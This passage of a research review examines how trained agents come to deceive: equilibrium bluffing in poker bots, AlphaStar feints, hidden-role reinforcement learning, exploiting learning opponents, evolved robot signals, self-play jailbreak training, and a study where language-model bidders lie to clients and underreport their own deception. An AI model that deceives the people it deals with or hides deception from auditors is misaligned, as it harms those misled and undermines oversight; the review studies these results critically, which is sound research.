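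Ferguson and Ferguson's solution to the bluffing game shows why such bets can work. Suppose each player has put $50 into the pot, and the bettor's hand is strong or weak with equal chance. The equilibrium then depends on the size of the bet as follows:

| Bet into a $100 pot | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets the caller folds to | Bettor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | 33% | $16.67 |
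| $100 | 33% | 50% | $25.00 |
| $150 | 38% | 60% | $30.00 |
| $10,000 | almost 50% | 99% | $49.50 |

In this game, a larger bet earns more and also calls for more bluffing, so a bettor that improves by learning to make larger bets becomes more deceptive. In real poker, though, the caller may hold an even better hand, so a huge bet with a strong hand sometimes loses badly. Brown says that overbetting works only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. Top players had mostly avoided it because they associated it with bad players who bet everything for no reason.

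At the end of each day, Libratus's developers also gave the human players a log of every hand the program had held. Brown estimates that a player ordinarily sees the opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. The professionals could therefore look up which large bets had been bluffs and adjust, but they still lost. Their loss is much better evidence that Libratus bluffed at the right rate than a single successful bluff against a surprised opponent would be. It isn't proof, because people studying logs between sessions are still far from playing a best response.

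*AI Deception* adds that Pluribus, a later program that beat professionals at six-player poker, bluffed people into folding. This is harder to interpret because an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a particular payoff when there are more than two players. Several opponents can change their play at once. Pluribus's results show that its bluffs worked on professionals, but the test as stated here applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

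### Did AlphaStar learn to feint?

*AI Deception* also reports that AlphaStar learned to distract opponents by sending forces to an area it had no intention of attacking, and that such abilities helped it defeat 99.8% of active players. The paper cites only one source for the feint, a January 2019 Vox article by Kelsey Piper, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, which covered a demonstration of an early version of AlphaStar. The 99.8% figure belongs to a later version, which DeepMind announced in October 2019.

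The early version of AlphaStar won ten of eleven games against two professionals. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the first ten games to 12 and 19 December 2018 and the last, played live, to 24 January 2019. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the ten winning agents could in effect view the whole map at once, though the fog still hid enemy units. A new agent with a more human field of view played the last game and lost to Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who scouted carefully.

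DeepMind calls the January agent a preliminary version. By October, the developers had given AlphaStar a camera view and stricter limits on how fast it could act. It could also play all three races, and its league no longer reused agents from earlier experiments.

*AI Deception* doesn't say in which game the feint occurred, so the claim rests on some part of an eleven-game demonstration and is little evidence about the agent that reached the 99.8% ranking. Even for the early agents, the evidence is weak. When an army approaches one base and then attacks another, the agent may be feinting, or it may have found the first base too well defended. An agent that can view the whole map can easily run two real attacks at once, and a spectator might take the weaker one for a distraction.

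Human opponents may also have reacted badly because the play was new to them. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz says that AlphaStar sometimes used strategies unfamiliar to the professionals, so it was unclear whether its strategies were better than theirs or only surprising. A feint that depends on surprise would fail the test.

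It is still plausible that AlphaStar feinted. StarCraft hides enemy movements, and defenders have to take threats seriously because some of them are real, so feints could well be part of equilibrium play. Researchers could look for them in the replays DeepMind has published of the later agent's ranked games. Until someone does, the bluffs of Libratus and DeepNash are better examples of learned deception than AlphaStar's play.

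### Hidden roles without a reward for deception

If the best policy in a game involves deception, we might expect training to find it without help. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) tested this in a game inspired by Werewolf and Among Us. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of a map. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier earns points by cutting down trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's roles from how they move and shoot.

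The researchers trained four groups of agents on the game's ordinary rewards. In four more, red also earned a bonus for misleading others about its role. The bonus for an action a was −log ρ, with

ρ = π_true(a) / Σ π_z(a)·P(z).

Here π_true(a) is how likely the observer thinks a player with red's true role is to take the action. The sum averages the action's likelihood over every possible role z, weighted by the observer's current belief P(z). For example, suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red, and the player does something that a red soldier would do 50% of the time and anyone else 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion rises to 56%, and the bonus is about −1. If the player instead does something that red would do 5% of the time and others 10% of the time, the suspicion falls to 11% and the bonus is about +0.6. The agents estimated these quantities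 with a separate network because they couldn't read each other's beliefs.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. With it, red learned to earn a high bonus and did somewhat better in the game:

| | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Red's average score (from −10 to 10) | −8.71 | −7.21 |
| Probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 | 0.617 |

Aitchison and colleagues describe the effect on red's score as minor, and it appeared only at the end of training. Red scores 10 for killing the general, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue completes the rescue. Judging by its scores, red prevented the rescue in roughly 6% to 9% of games without the bonus and about twice as often with it (14% to 19%), but still lost most games.

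Blue soldiers facing deceptive red players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617, with a margin of error of 0.08. If they had known only the size of each team, the average would have been 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deception left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. They may be right, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error and could be chance.

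Aitchison and colleagues offer two explanations for the honest red players. Deception may be worth less in this game than they expected, or an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. Red did better at the original task when it was trained with a bonus for deception, which favours the second explanation. But the blue opponents in the evaluation came from all eight training groups, and half of them had never trained against a red player with the bonus. Some of red's gain may have come from fooling unprepared opponents. To find out, researchers would have to freeze the deceptive red player and train new blue teams against it.

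The training method may also have made deception harder to find. The agents learned by PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, well below the values that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues in other hidden-information games. With so low a coefficient, a red player may stop exploring before it discovers a sequence of innocent-looking moves that benefits it later. The games differ too much for this to be more than a possibility, but it would be easy to test.

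The green player never received the bonus, but its actions, which at first revealed its role, increasingly misled others about it as training went on. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, so blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, and green had to hide its role to survive. If so, green should shift less toward deception in the groups where red has no bonus. Blue stayed honest throughout, probably because blue soldiers have to recognize each other to move the general together.

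These results complicate both views. The unrewarded red player faced opponents who couldn't see its role and still didn't learn to deceive, so hidden information alone isn't enough for training to produce deception. But green's drift shows that an agent can learn deception without being rewarded for it directly.

### What each training method should do

Putting the test together with the way each method chooses opponents gives some predictions for two-player zero-sum games.

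| Training method | Deception that fails against a best response | Bluffs and feints that belong to equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Naive self-play | May disappear and return | May swing between too often and too rarely |
| Regularized self-play | Should fade as the penalty shrinks | Should stay, close to the equilibrium rate |
| All past opponents | Should slowly fade from the average policy | Average policy should approach an equilibrium rate, but the latest policy may not |
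| League training | Should disappear from main agents if exploiters find the counter; exploiters may still use it | Should stay if exploiters punish both too much and too little |
| Varied population | May stay if enough partners fall for it | Undecided, because the best rate depends on the partners |

Regularized self-play can leave some useless deception in place, especially if it barely lowers the agent's payoff. Suppose a feint lowers the payoff by 0.1 and the defender always ignores it. If the agent has two actions and a penalty pulls it toward choosing them equally often, its log-odds of feinting settle at −0.1/α, where α is the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.1, the agent still feints 27% of the time. At α = 0.01, it feints less than once in 20,000 opportunities. A developer who stops shrinking the penalty too early could therefore see pointless feints and wrongly conclude that they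 are part of good play.

League training is the hardest case to predict, because exploiters may keep using deception that the main agent has learned to counter but not to use. A count of deceptive moves across the whole league would combine the moves of both kinds of agent.

These predictions are mostly untested, because very few studies compare how often agents deceive under different training methods. Aitchison and colleagues changed the reward but not the training method. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms, but they measured exploitability, which doesn't distinguish too much deception from too little. In the bluffing game, a bettor that bluffs with a quarter of its weak hands and one that bluffs with half of them both have an exploitability of 1/12.

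A direct comparison would be fairly easy in a poker game small enough to solve exactly. Researchers could train agents with each method, record how often they bet with each weak hand, and compare that rate with the equilibrium rate. If the game had several equilibria, they would need to compare it with the range of rates those equilibria allow.

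## Whether agents should exploit weak opponents or only avoid being exploited

A poker agent playing an equilibrium policy bluffs at the same rate against a world champion as against someone who folds every hand. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a policy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, but it wins much less from a weak opponent than a policy that targets that opponent's mistakes. To win more, the agent has to depart from equilibrium, which a better opponent can then exploit.

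The bluffing game shows how much the bettor can gain or lose at different bluffing rates:

| Share of weak hands bluffed | Earnings if the caller always folds | Earnings if the caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (equilibrium) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Above the equilibrium rate, each extra bluff gains twice as much against a folder as it loses against a caller, so always bluffing is better if the probability that the opponent still folds is above 1/3. The threshold is even lower for a bettor who can return to equilibrium after the first call, because they gain 2/3 on each hand while the opponent folds and lose only 1/3 on the hand that reveals the opponent has started calling.

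The case for sticking to equilibrium is that the opponent may be folding on purpose, perhaps until the stakes rise. The bettor also has to notice when the opponent changes strategy, which is easy here but may take thousands of hands in a game where each hand reveals little.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player has a model of the opponent, σ_fix, and assumes that the opponent follows it with probability p. Otherwise, the opponent can do anything, including whatever hurts the player most. The restricted Nash response is the policy π that maximizes

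p · u(π, σ_fix) + (1 − p) · min over σ of u(π, σ).

This gives an equilibrium policy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes how to compute it by solving a larger game, which begins with a random draw that only the opponent sees. The draw decides whether the opponent must follow the model or may play freely. Any method that finds equilibria can solve this larger game.

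Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more than π against the model. The second term in the formula equals (1 − p) × (the value of the game − π's exploitability). A policy that was at least as safe as π and earned more against the model would therefore have a higher total, but π already maximizes that total.

When the model in the bluffing game always folds, the solution jumps from bluffing at the equilibrium rate to always bluffing as p passes 1/3. The change is more gradual in poker, which has many decisions that can switch at different values of p. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little profit against the model greatly reduced exploitability.

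They built models of seven poker programs, typically from five million observed hands each, and computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model. They chose p to keep the exploitability of the restricted responses near 100, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who always folds loses 750.) These are the results for the responses to A60, a badly flawed program:

| Policy | Against A60 | Average against the other seven programs | Worst result |
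|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2170 | −472 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 | 0 |

The best responses were so specialized that all six designed to beat other programs lost to A60, even though a near-equilibrium program beat it comfortably. The restricted response avoided large losses but won much less than the near-equilibrium program against everyone except A60. On these figures, the restricted response is the best of the three policies if the chance of facing A60 is between about 8% and 23%. Near-equilibrium play earns more below that range, and the full best response earns more above it.

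In another test, a program chose among four counter-strategies during 1,000-hand matches, based on how well each was doing. Against two unfamiliar competition programs, the version choosing among restricted responses won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did, while the version choosing among best responses did poorly. The restricted responses therefore seem to have exploited weaknesses that many programs share.

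### Risking only what the opponent has lost

A restricted Nash response limits the expected loss per hand, even when the opponent has planted a false model. But a loss of 100 per hand adds up over a long match. Safe exploitation sets a stricter condition. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as trying to profit from an opponent's errors while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. An earlier paper with the same main title, Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), works out which departures from equilibrium meet this condition in repeated games.

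The basic idea is to track how much the opponent has lost through its errors and to risk no more than what remains of that amount. Suppose the rules of the bluffing game let the bettor check a strong hand and win only the ante. Against a caller who plays the equilibrium, betting a strong hand earns 5/3 on average, so checking it gives the caller 2/3. The caller can then risk an expected loss of 2/3. Always calling has an exploitability of 1/6, so the caller could always call for four hands and still be sure of the game's value over the whole match.

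The bettor facing a caller who always folds has no such balance, because the caller loses nothing by folding too often while the bettor plays the equilibrium. The first extra bluff would break the guarantee, so a strict safety rule forbids exploiting even the most obvious weakness in this game.

The rule also requires an equilibrium policy to start from, and no-limit hold'em is too large to compute one exactly. Jeary and Turrini extend safe exploitation to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) replaces the usual guarantee with "adaptation safety", which requires that adapting to an opponent not make an agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be. This is a more realistic standard for large games, since newly trained attackers have beaten even superhuman Go programs. But an agent that already has a serious weakness could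 meet this standard and still lose badly.

### AlphaExploitem and flawed poker players

An agent can also learn from experience when to exploit an opponent. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that uses its earlier hands against the same opponent. One network summarizes each completed hand, a second combines the summaries, and the agent uses the result with the current cards and bets.

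The agent learned by PPO against three groups of opponents:

- a league of its highest-rated past versions
- hand-written players with typical flaws, such as folding almost everything or raising almost everything
- a buffer of older checkpoints, which kept their own ability to respond to earlier hands

In Leduc poker, the researchers tested the agent on the eight flawed players from training and on twelve it had never met. They also hid the earlier hands from the finished agent to see how much it relied on them. Average winnings, in big blinds per hand, were as follows:

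| Policy | Flawed players from training | New flawed players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem earned more than twice as much as the equilibrium policy in both tests, and most of the difference came from remembering earlier hands. It also did well against the new players, so it had learned to recognize kinds of mistakes and not just particular opponents. In Kuhn poker, a smaller three-card game, it earned 0.38 against familiar players but only 0.10 against new ones. The equilibrium policy earned 0.08 against familiar players and 0.04 against new ones.

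How much robustness the agent gave up is much less clear. Against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc, it lost slightly, as did a baseline trained only in a league. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that learning to exploit others did not weaken the agent against such opponents. But an equilibrium opponent doesn't search for weaknesses. In the Leduc experiment by Timbers and colleagues, a best response won over three times as much from an agent as a near-equilibrium program did.

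The flawed test players also didn't adapt to the agent. The least predictable one, in Kuhn poker, alternated between two styles every 50 hands. A harder test would be to freeze AlphaExploitem and train an attacker on complete 100-hand sessions, rewarding it only for its total winnings. The attacker could learn to fold early, wait for the agent to start bluffing too much, and call. AlphaExploitem may have learned some caution from the older checkpoints, but Murgoci and colleagues don't report running this test.

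### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured both how much an agent exploits its opponents and how well it avoids being exploited. They collected 43 bots from two programming competitions in the early 2000s. Some are simple, such as one that always plays rock, while others try to predict the opponent's next move from earlier ones. Each match has 1,000 rounds, and a player gains 1 point for each round won and loses 1 for each round lost.

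An agent's score is its average winnings against all 43 bots minus the most it loses to any one of them. The equilibrium strategy, which plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, wins nothing on average, even against the bot that always plays rock. A best response to that bot would win all 1,000 points.

| Player | Average winnings per match | Most lost to one bot | Score |
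|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (competition winner) | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder (competition winner) | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL (trained on the population) | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Best regret-minimizing agent | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Equal random play | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The loss of 9 for random play is noise, because the measure takes the worst of 43 imprecise averages. Regularized Nash dynamics, the method behind DeepNash, scored between −50 and −25. It was hard to exploit but won nothing from the weak bots. This is consistent with the method's aim, which is equilibrium, but an agent trained this way would do badly in a tournament with many weak players.

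PopRL is inspired by the restricted Nash response. It plays some training matches against randomly chosen bots and the rest against another PopRL agent that is also learning. It learns to exploit mistakes by playing the bots, while matches against the other agent discourage it from becoming predictable. It is also trained to identify its opponent, which had helped an earlier version exploit bots it had not trained against.

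PopRL's score probably overstates how well it would do against new opponents, because it was tested on the same 43 bots it trained against. In a separate experiment, an agent trained only to exploit bots won about 220 points per match when it had practised against all of them. When the researchers held back ten bots for testing, agents trained on the other 33 won only 120 to 130 points per match against those ten. The bots are also weaker attackers than agents trained to exploit a specific opponent. Lanctot and colleagues trained new exploiters against each bot, and these exploiters beat it by 420 points on average, compared with 316 for the best opponent among the existing bots. They did not report training an exploiter against PopRL.

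### Exploiting an opponent that learns from the past

Exploiting a player's habits is risky if that player can change them on purpose. Ahmadi and colleagues study this risk for what they call count-based learners, whose next move depends only on how often the other player has used each action. The simplest such learner plays whatever would have scored best against those past actions, as fictitious play does. This makes sense if the other player's future moves will follow the same frequencies, but a deceptive player can exploit the learner by keeping those frequencies and choosing when to play each action.

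Suppose a caller in the bluffing game learns by fictitious play, and so switches from folding to calling whenever the bettor's past bluffing rate rises above 1/3. A bettor who knows this bluffs with any weak hand when the caller is about to fold and never bluffs when it is about to call. The bluffing rate then hovers around 1/3, so the caller folds in one round out of three and calls in the other two. The bettor earns

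(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 2/3

per hand, twice the value of the game. Its overall bluffing rate is exactly the equilibrium rate, so a record of frequencies would show nothing wrong.

A caller can also exploit a bettor that learns by fictitious play. A caller who anticipates the bettor's moves can call when the bettor is about to bluff and fold otherwise, which holds the bettor's payoff to zero in every round.

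In these examples, each misleading move is also the best move at the time, but Ahmadi and colleagues show that deception sometimes requires a sacrifice. In one of their games, which is not zero-sum, a player who always takes the best immediate payoff earns 1 per round. A player who instead accepts zero every other round can keep luring the opponent into a move that gives the player B in the rounds between, and B can be arbitrarily large. The pool shark's early losses are the same kind of sacrifice.

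They call the extra profit the deception bonus, and measure it against the best a player could do by announcing a fixed policy and sticking to it. In the bluffing game with a learning caller, the bonus is 1/3 per hand. They prove several results about its size:

- The bonus can be arbitrarily large if payoffs are unbounded.
- Even with bounded payoffs, it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner never catches on.
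- Some games have no bonus, for example if one action is always best for the learner.

They also simulated random games and found much larger bonuses in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests were not directly opposed. The bonus in zero-sum games grew with the number of available actions.

Planning the best deception can be difficult. Let c record how often the deceiver has used each action, and let f(c) be the learner's response. The most the deceiver can have earned by the time it reaches c is

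V(c) = max over a of [V(c − a) + u(a, f(c − a))],

where c − a is the same record with one fewer use of action a. Working upward from an empty record gives the best sequence, but the number of records grows roughly as T^k for T rounds and k actions. In one game with only five actions, the deceiver needs 12,901 rounds to set up and collect a single payoff.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, in general, finding a sequence within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This gives a learner little protection, because the result concerns the hardest games, and a simple rule is enough in the bluffing game. The paper also gives an algorithm for use against learners that remember only their last m rounds. It earns at least half the maximum, and its running time grows polynomially with m when the number of actions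 is fixed.

This is consistent with Robinson's proof that fictitious play converges in zero-sum games, because the proof assumes that both players follow the procedure, so neither times its moves to mislead the other. If a deployed agent keeps learning this way, opponents who understand how it learns can exploit it.

Over a long match, a regret-minimizing agent does almost as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, no opponent, however deceptive, can therefore keep its average winnings below the value of the game in the long run. The best such agent in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark still won 165 points per match without having trained on the bots, while PopRL, which had trained on them, won 258.

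## Whether the results hold for language agents and games with mixed interests

An equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game only when two players have exactly opposed interests. Language agents, programs that act through a large language model, will often work in situations where interests partly overlap. For example, a contractor and a client both gain from a good contract, but the contractor may also gain from a bad one. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) calls such interactions mixed-motive and considers them less studied and more open to deception than purely competitive ones.

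### Trust as one of several equilibria

Suppose half of all contractors are qualified, and only the contractor knows whether they are. A client gains 1 by hiring a qualified contractor and loses 2 by hiring an unqualified one. Any contractor gains 1 from being hired, but an unqualified one then loses 2 in future business when the work goes wrong. The average payoffs are as follows, with the client's first:

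| | Client hires whoever claims to be qualified | Client never hires |
|---|---|---|
| Only qualified contractors make the claim | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| All contractors make the claim | −1/2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Honest claims and a trusting client form an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing alone. It is also an equilibrium if every contractor makes the claim, true or not, and the client never hires. When the client ignores claims, a contractor loses nothing by making a false one, and an honest contractor can't restore trust alone.

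In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, and a policy from one equilibrium is safe against an opponent playing another. Neither is true in this game. A client that learned to trust in the honest equilibrium earns 1/2 per contractor there, but loses 1/2 per contractor when it meets contractors from the other equilibrium. Those contractors also earn less than honest ones would. Exploitability is measured against an opponent that wants to do as much damage as possible, so it is a poor guide to how well the client will do in practice.

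Without the loss of future business as a penalty for lying, honesty is no longer stable. An unqualified contractor then gains 1 by lying to a trusting client, so all unqualified contractors lie, the client stops hiring, and both sides lose the 1/2 they earned before. This kind of loss could not occur in the bluffing game because the players had no joint profit.

Which equilibrium a training run reaches can depend on where it starts. The client profits from hiring contractors who claim to be qualified only while fewer than half of the unqualified ones make that claim. If more than half make it when training begins, the client may quickly learn to stop hiring, and the contractors then have no reason to stop lying. The training population matters too, because a client that trains with a mixture of honest contractors and contractors who always claim to be qualified will learn to trust claims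 only if more than half of the contractors are honest.

The convergence results for fictitious play and regularized self-play concern two-player zero-sum games, so they don't establish which equilibrium players will reach in other games. There, players' average strategies may never converge, as Shapley's example showed.

### Robots that evolved honest and misleading signals

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) produced both reliable and deceptive signalling in the same simulated environment. Colonies of ten robots searched an arena that contained food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison. They could also switch on a blue light, without penalty, that the others could see. But only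 eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that revealed where the food was might lose its place.

Thirty genes set the connections in each robot's small neural network. The researchers started with random genes and bred the robots for 500 generations. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. For each new generation, the researchers chose as parents either the best fifth of individual robots or all the robots from the best fifth of colonies. They ran each combination 20 times and compared the results with those of colonies whose blue lights didn't work.

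| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Signals that evolved | Effect of working lights on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Useful | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Useful | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Useful | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Deceptive | Lower |

Even the honest robots did not all settle on the same convention. Among clones bred from the best colonies, robots in 12 runs lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Robots averaged 260 points when they signalled food and 197 when they signalled poison, but no run switched conventions in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have broken the system, so the robots were stuck with whichever convention they had developed first.

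Unrelated robots that competed as individuals lit up blue when they were far from the food. Surprisingly, other robots still tended to approach the light in 17 of 20 runs. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, and because they gathered around the food, blue light was a fairly good sign of food. Once robots had evolved to follow it, flashing elsewhere drew competitors away. The attraction to blue light weakened in the last 200 generations.

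*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) later tested five levels of relatedness, with selection always acting on individuals. Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose, with a correlation of 0.58. When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, so the signals seem to explain that effect.

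How often the robots signalled was a poor measure of how honest they were. Populations that signalled more performed worse if the robots were unrelated but better if they were clones. A developer who tried to judge the honesty of language agents by how much information they volunteered would face the same problem.

The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes a similar pattern, in which a swarm does better at its designers' task when each robot's interests are closely aligned with the group's.

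The clones became honest because a robot that helped its colony also helped copies of its own genes reach the next generation. Ordinary self-play lacks this incentive, even though one network plays both sides, because each side learns from its own reward and the speaker gets no credit when the listener does well. Population-based training that copies the highest-scoring individuals from a mixed population is closer to the one condition in which the robots became deceptive. A developer could change these incentives by rewarding agents partly for the group's results.

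Training agents with shared interests carries a different risk. Chelărescu reviews methods that let agents reward each other to encourage cooperation, and notes that most of this research assumes identical or very similar agents. An agent trained only in such a group may never have met a partner whose rewards lead it to act against its own interests.

### Self-play with language models

A language model chooses its moves by writing text, so its opponents also influence which situations and arguments appear in its training data. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) compared opponents for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in six games, including Connect Four, Liar's Dice and Kuhn poker. The opponents were a random player, a copy of the model, and a search program at six strengths.

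Their training method, SCO-PAL, has three steps.

1. The model plays 1,000 games against the chosen opponent.
2. Each move in each situation gets a score equal to the share of games containing it that the player went on to win.
3. The model learns to imitate moves that scored above 0.5, and then to prefer them to the lower-scoring ones.

Self-play gave the best average win rate against four test opponents: the random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is probably because evenly matched games produced more varied moves and a better balance of good and bad ones. Before training, the model won 57% of games against the random player but only 5% against the strongest search program, so games against that program gave it few successful moves to learn from. Repeating the data from games against the weakest search program to match the amount from self-play made the results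 worse.

After self-play training, the model won 55% of its games against the April 2024 version of GPT-4. This is evidence that a copy of itself is a good first opponent for a weak language agent. It provides little evidence about leagues or varied populations, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test either one or train against a pool of past versions. They also measured win rates only against fixed opponents and didn't train an attacker to look for weaknesses. All six games are competitive two-player games, so the results don't show how such an agent would behave if it could gain from being trusted.

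Self-play can also make a language model harder to misuse. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both an attacker, which wrote prompts that might draw out harmful answers, and a defender, which learned to respond safely. Both roles kept learning throughout. The attacker also scored if the defender refused a harmless request, so refusing everything was not a good defence.

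The researchers prove that a defender at equilibrium never gives a response that the reward model rates as unsafe, whatever the prompt. The defender can always refuse, and the proof assumes that refusing is worth zero, so an equilibrium policy can't do worse than zero against any attack. This guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum, on training reaching an equilibrium, and on the reward model judging safety correctly. The researchers acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

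The experiments covered five models from the Llama and Qwen families. On one set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded against the largest model 74% of the time before training. The success rate fell to 51% after training on fixed attacks and to 37% after self-play. The attackers also improved, using more varied tactics when the defender kept learning. Their most common tactic then accounted for at most 30% of prompts, compared with 86% when they trained against a fixed defender.

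These results support the general case for opponents that adapt, though they compare self-play only with a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues mention separate work that used population-based training to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, but they do not compare the two approaches. As in Go, learning to resist one attacker did not make the defender safe from others. A method that plans attacks over several turns of conversation still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three self-play models tested, down from a range of 76% to 88%.

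### Language agents bidding for contracts

The most direct evidence on whether competition makes language agents deceptive comes from Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders claimed, and an auditor, who saw the private profiles and counted false claims.

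Six models acted as bidders. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on the transcript and rewrote its own instructions once. Its weights never changed. In the neutral version, the agent received no guidance on honesty. In two others, the researchers steered it toward honest or deceptive strategies.

The agents often lied before they had a chance to adapt. Every model made at least one false claim in at least 84% of single-turn sessions, even without permission to deceive. The next table shows what changed after one reflection when the agents had permission.

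| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% | 3.17 → 3.74 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% | 3.88 → 3.92 |
| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 3.58 → 3.84 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% | 3.42 → 3.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% | 3.40 → 3.72 |

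The share of conversational turns containing deception rose for all six models, by 6 to 14 percentage points, and Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by improving their lies. But the number of false claims changed much less than the win rates, and Qwen made slightly fewer even though its win rate rose the most. The agents may have learned to lie more convincingly, or just to write better proposals. Their win rates also started very low, so almost any change of approach could raise them more than it could lower them.

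Better evidence suggests that the deception was not simply confusion. In the neutral version, the researchers classified Gemini's reflections as choosing deception in 80% of turns and Qwen's in 60%. When the agents assessed their own statements, they identified all the deception the auditor had found. After being steered toward deception, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of it.

The researchers also claim that deceptive strategies transfer better than honest ones. They took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deceptive strategies, whereas Qwen won 67% of the time with an honest one. If each new scenario counts once, the difference is nine wins to six, which is too small to support a general rule. All nine were bidding scenarios, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that learns to deceive in one game will deceive in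 unrelated tasks.

The honest strategies weren't reliably honest either. When steered toward honesty, Gemini won every contract in the main test, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral version. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, although they define the count as the number of distinct deceptive claims. By that definition, the comparison is partly between two kinds of deceptive agent.

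The researchers describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. A single round of reflection can't establish this. They would need to let a mostly deceptive population keep adapting, introduce a few honest agents, and see whether honesty spreads.

*Evolving Deception* tests how agents adapt to competition but doesn't compare training populations. Its client never learns which contracts went badly, and liars lose no future business. In the contractor example above, honesty collapses without that loss. The client in the experiment also can't refuse to hire, because it has to pick one of the two bidders. The experiment therefore shows that competition can produce deception when listeners don't adapt, but it doesn't test what would happen if they did.

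### Do listeners learn, or do lies get better?

One view is that varied opponents will eventually make lying ineffective, because listeners learn which messages to ignore. Another is that competition selects for lies that are harder to detect. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (not the paper by Park and colleagues) takes the second view, arguing that attempts to reduce deception create selection pressure that pushes models toward more covert forms of it.

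The best evidence that listeners learn comes from robots. In another experiment with food and poison, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, evolved groups of unrelated robots that competed as individuals. They measured how well blue light revealed the direction of the food, from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect information. The measure compares how often the food lies in the brightest quarter of a robot's view, the second brightest, and so on:

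information = (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H is the entropy of those four frequencies and H_max is its value when all four are equal.

The information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, roughly what would result if the brightest quarter contained the food 52% of the time and each of the other quarters 16%. Robots then evolved to switch off their lights near the food. Other robots became less attracted to blue light, but neither the average attraction nor the information ever fell to zero.

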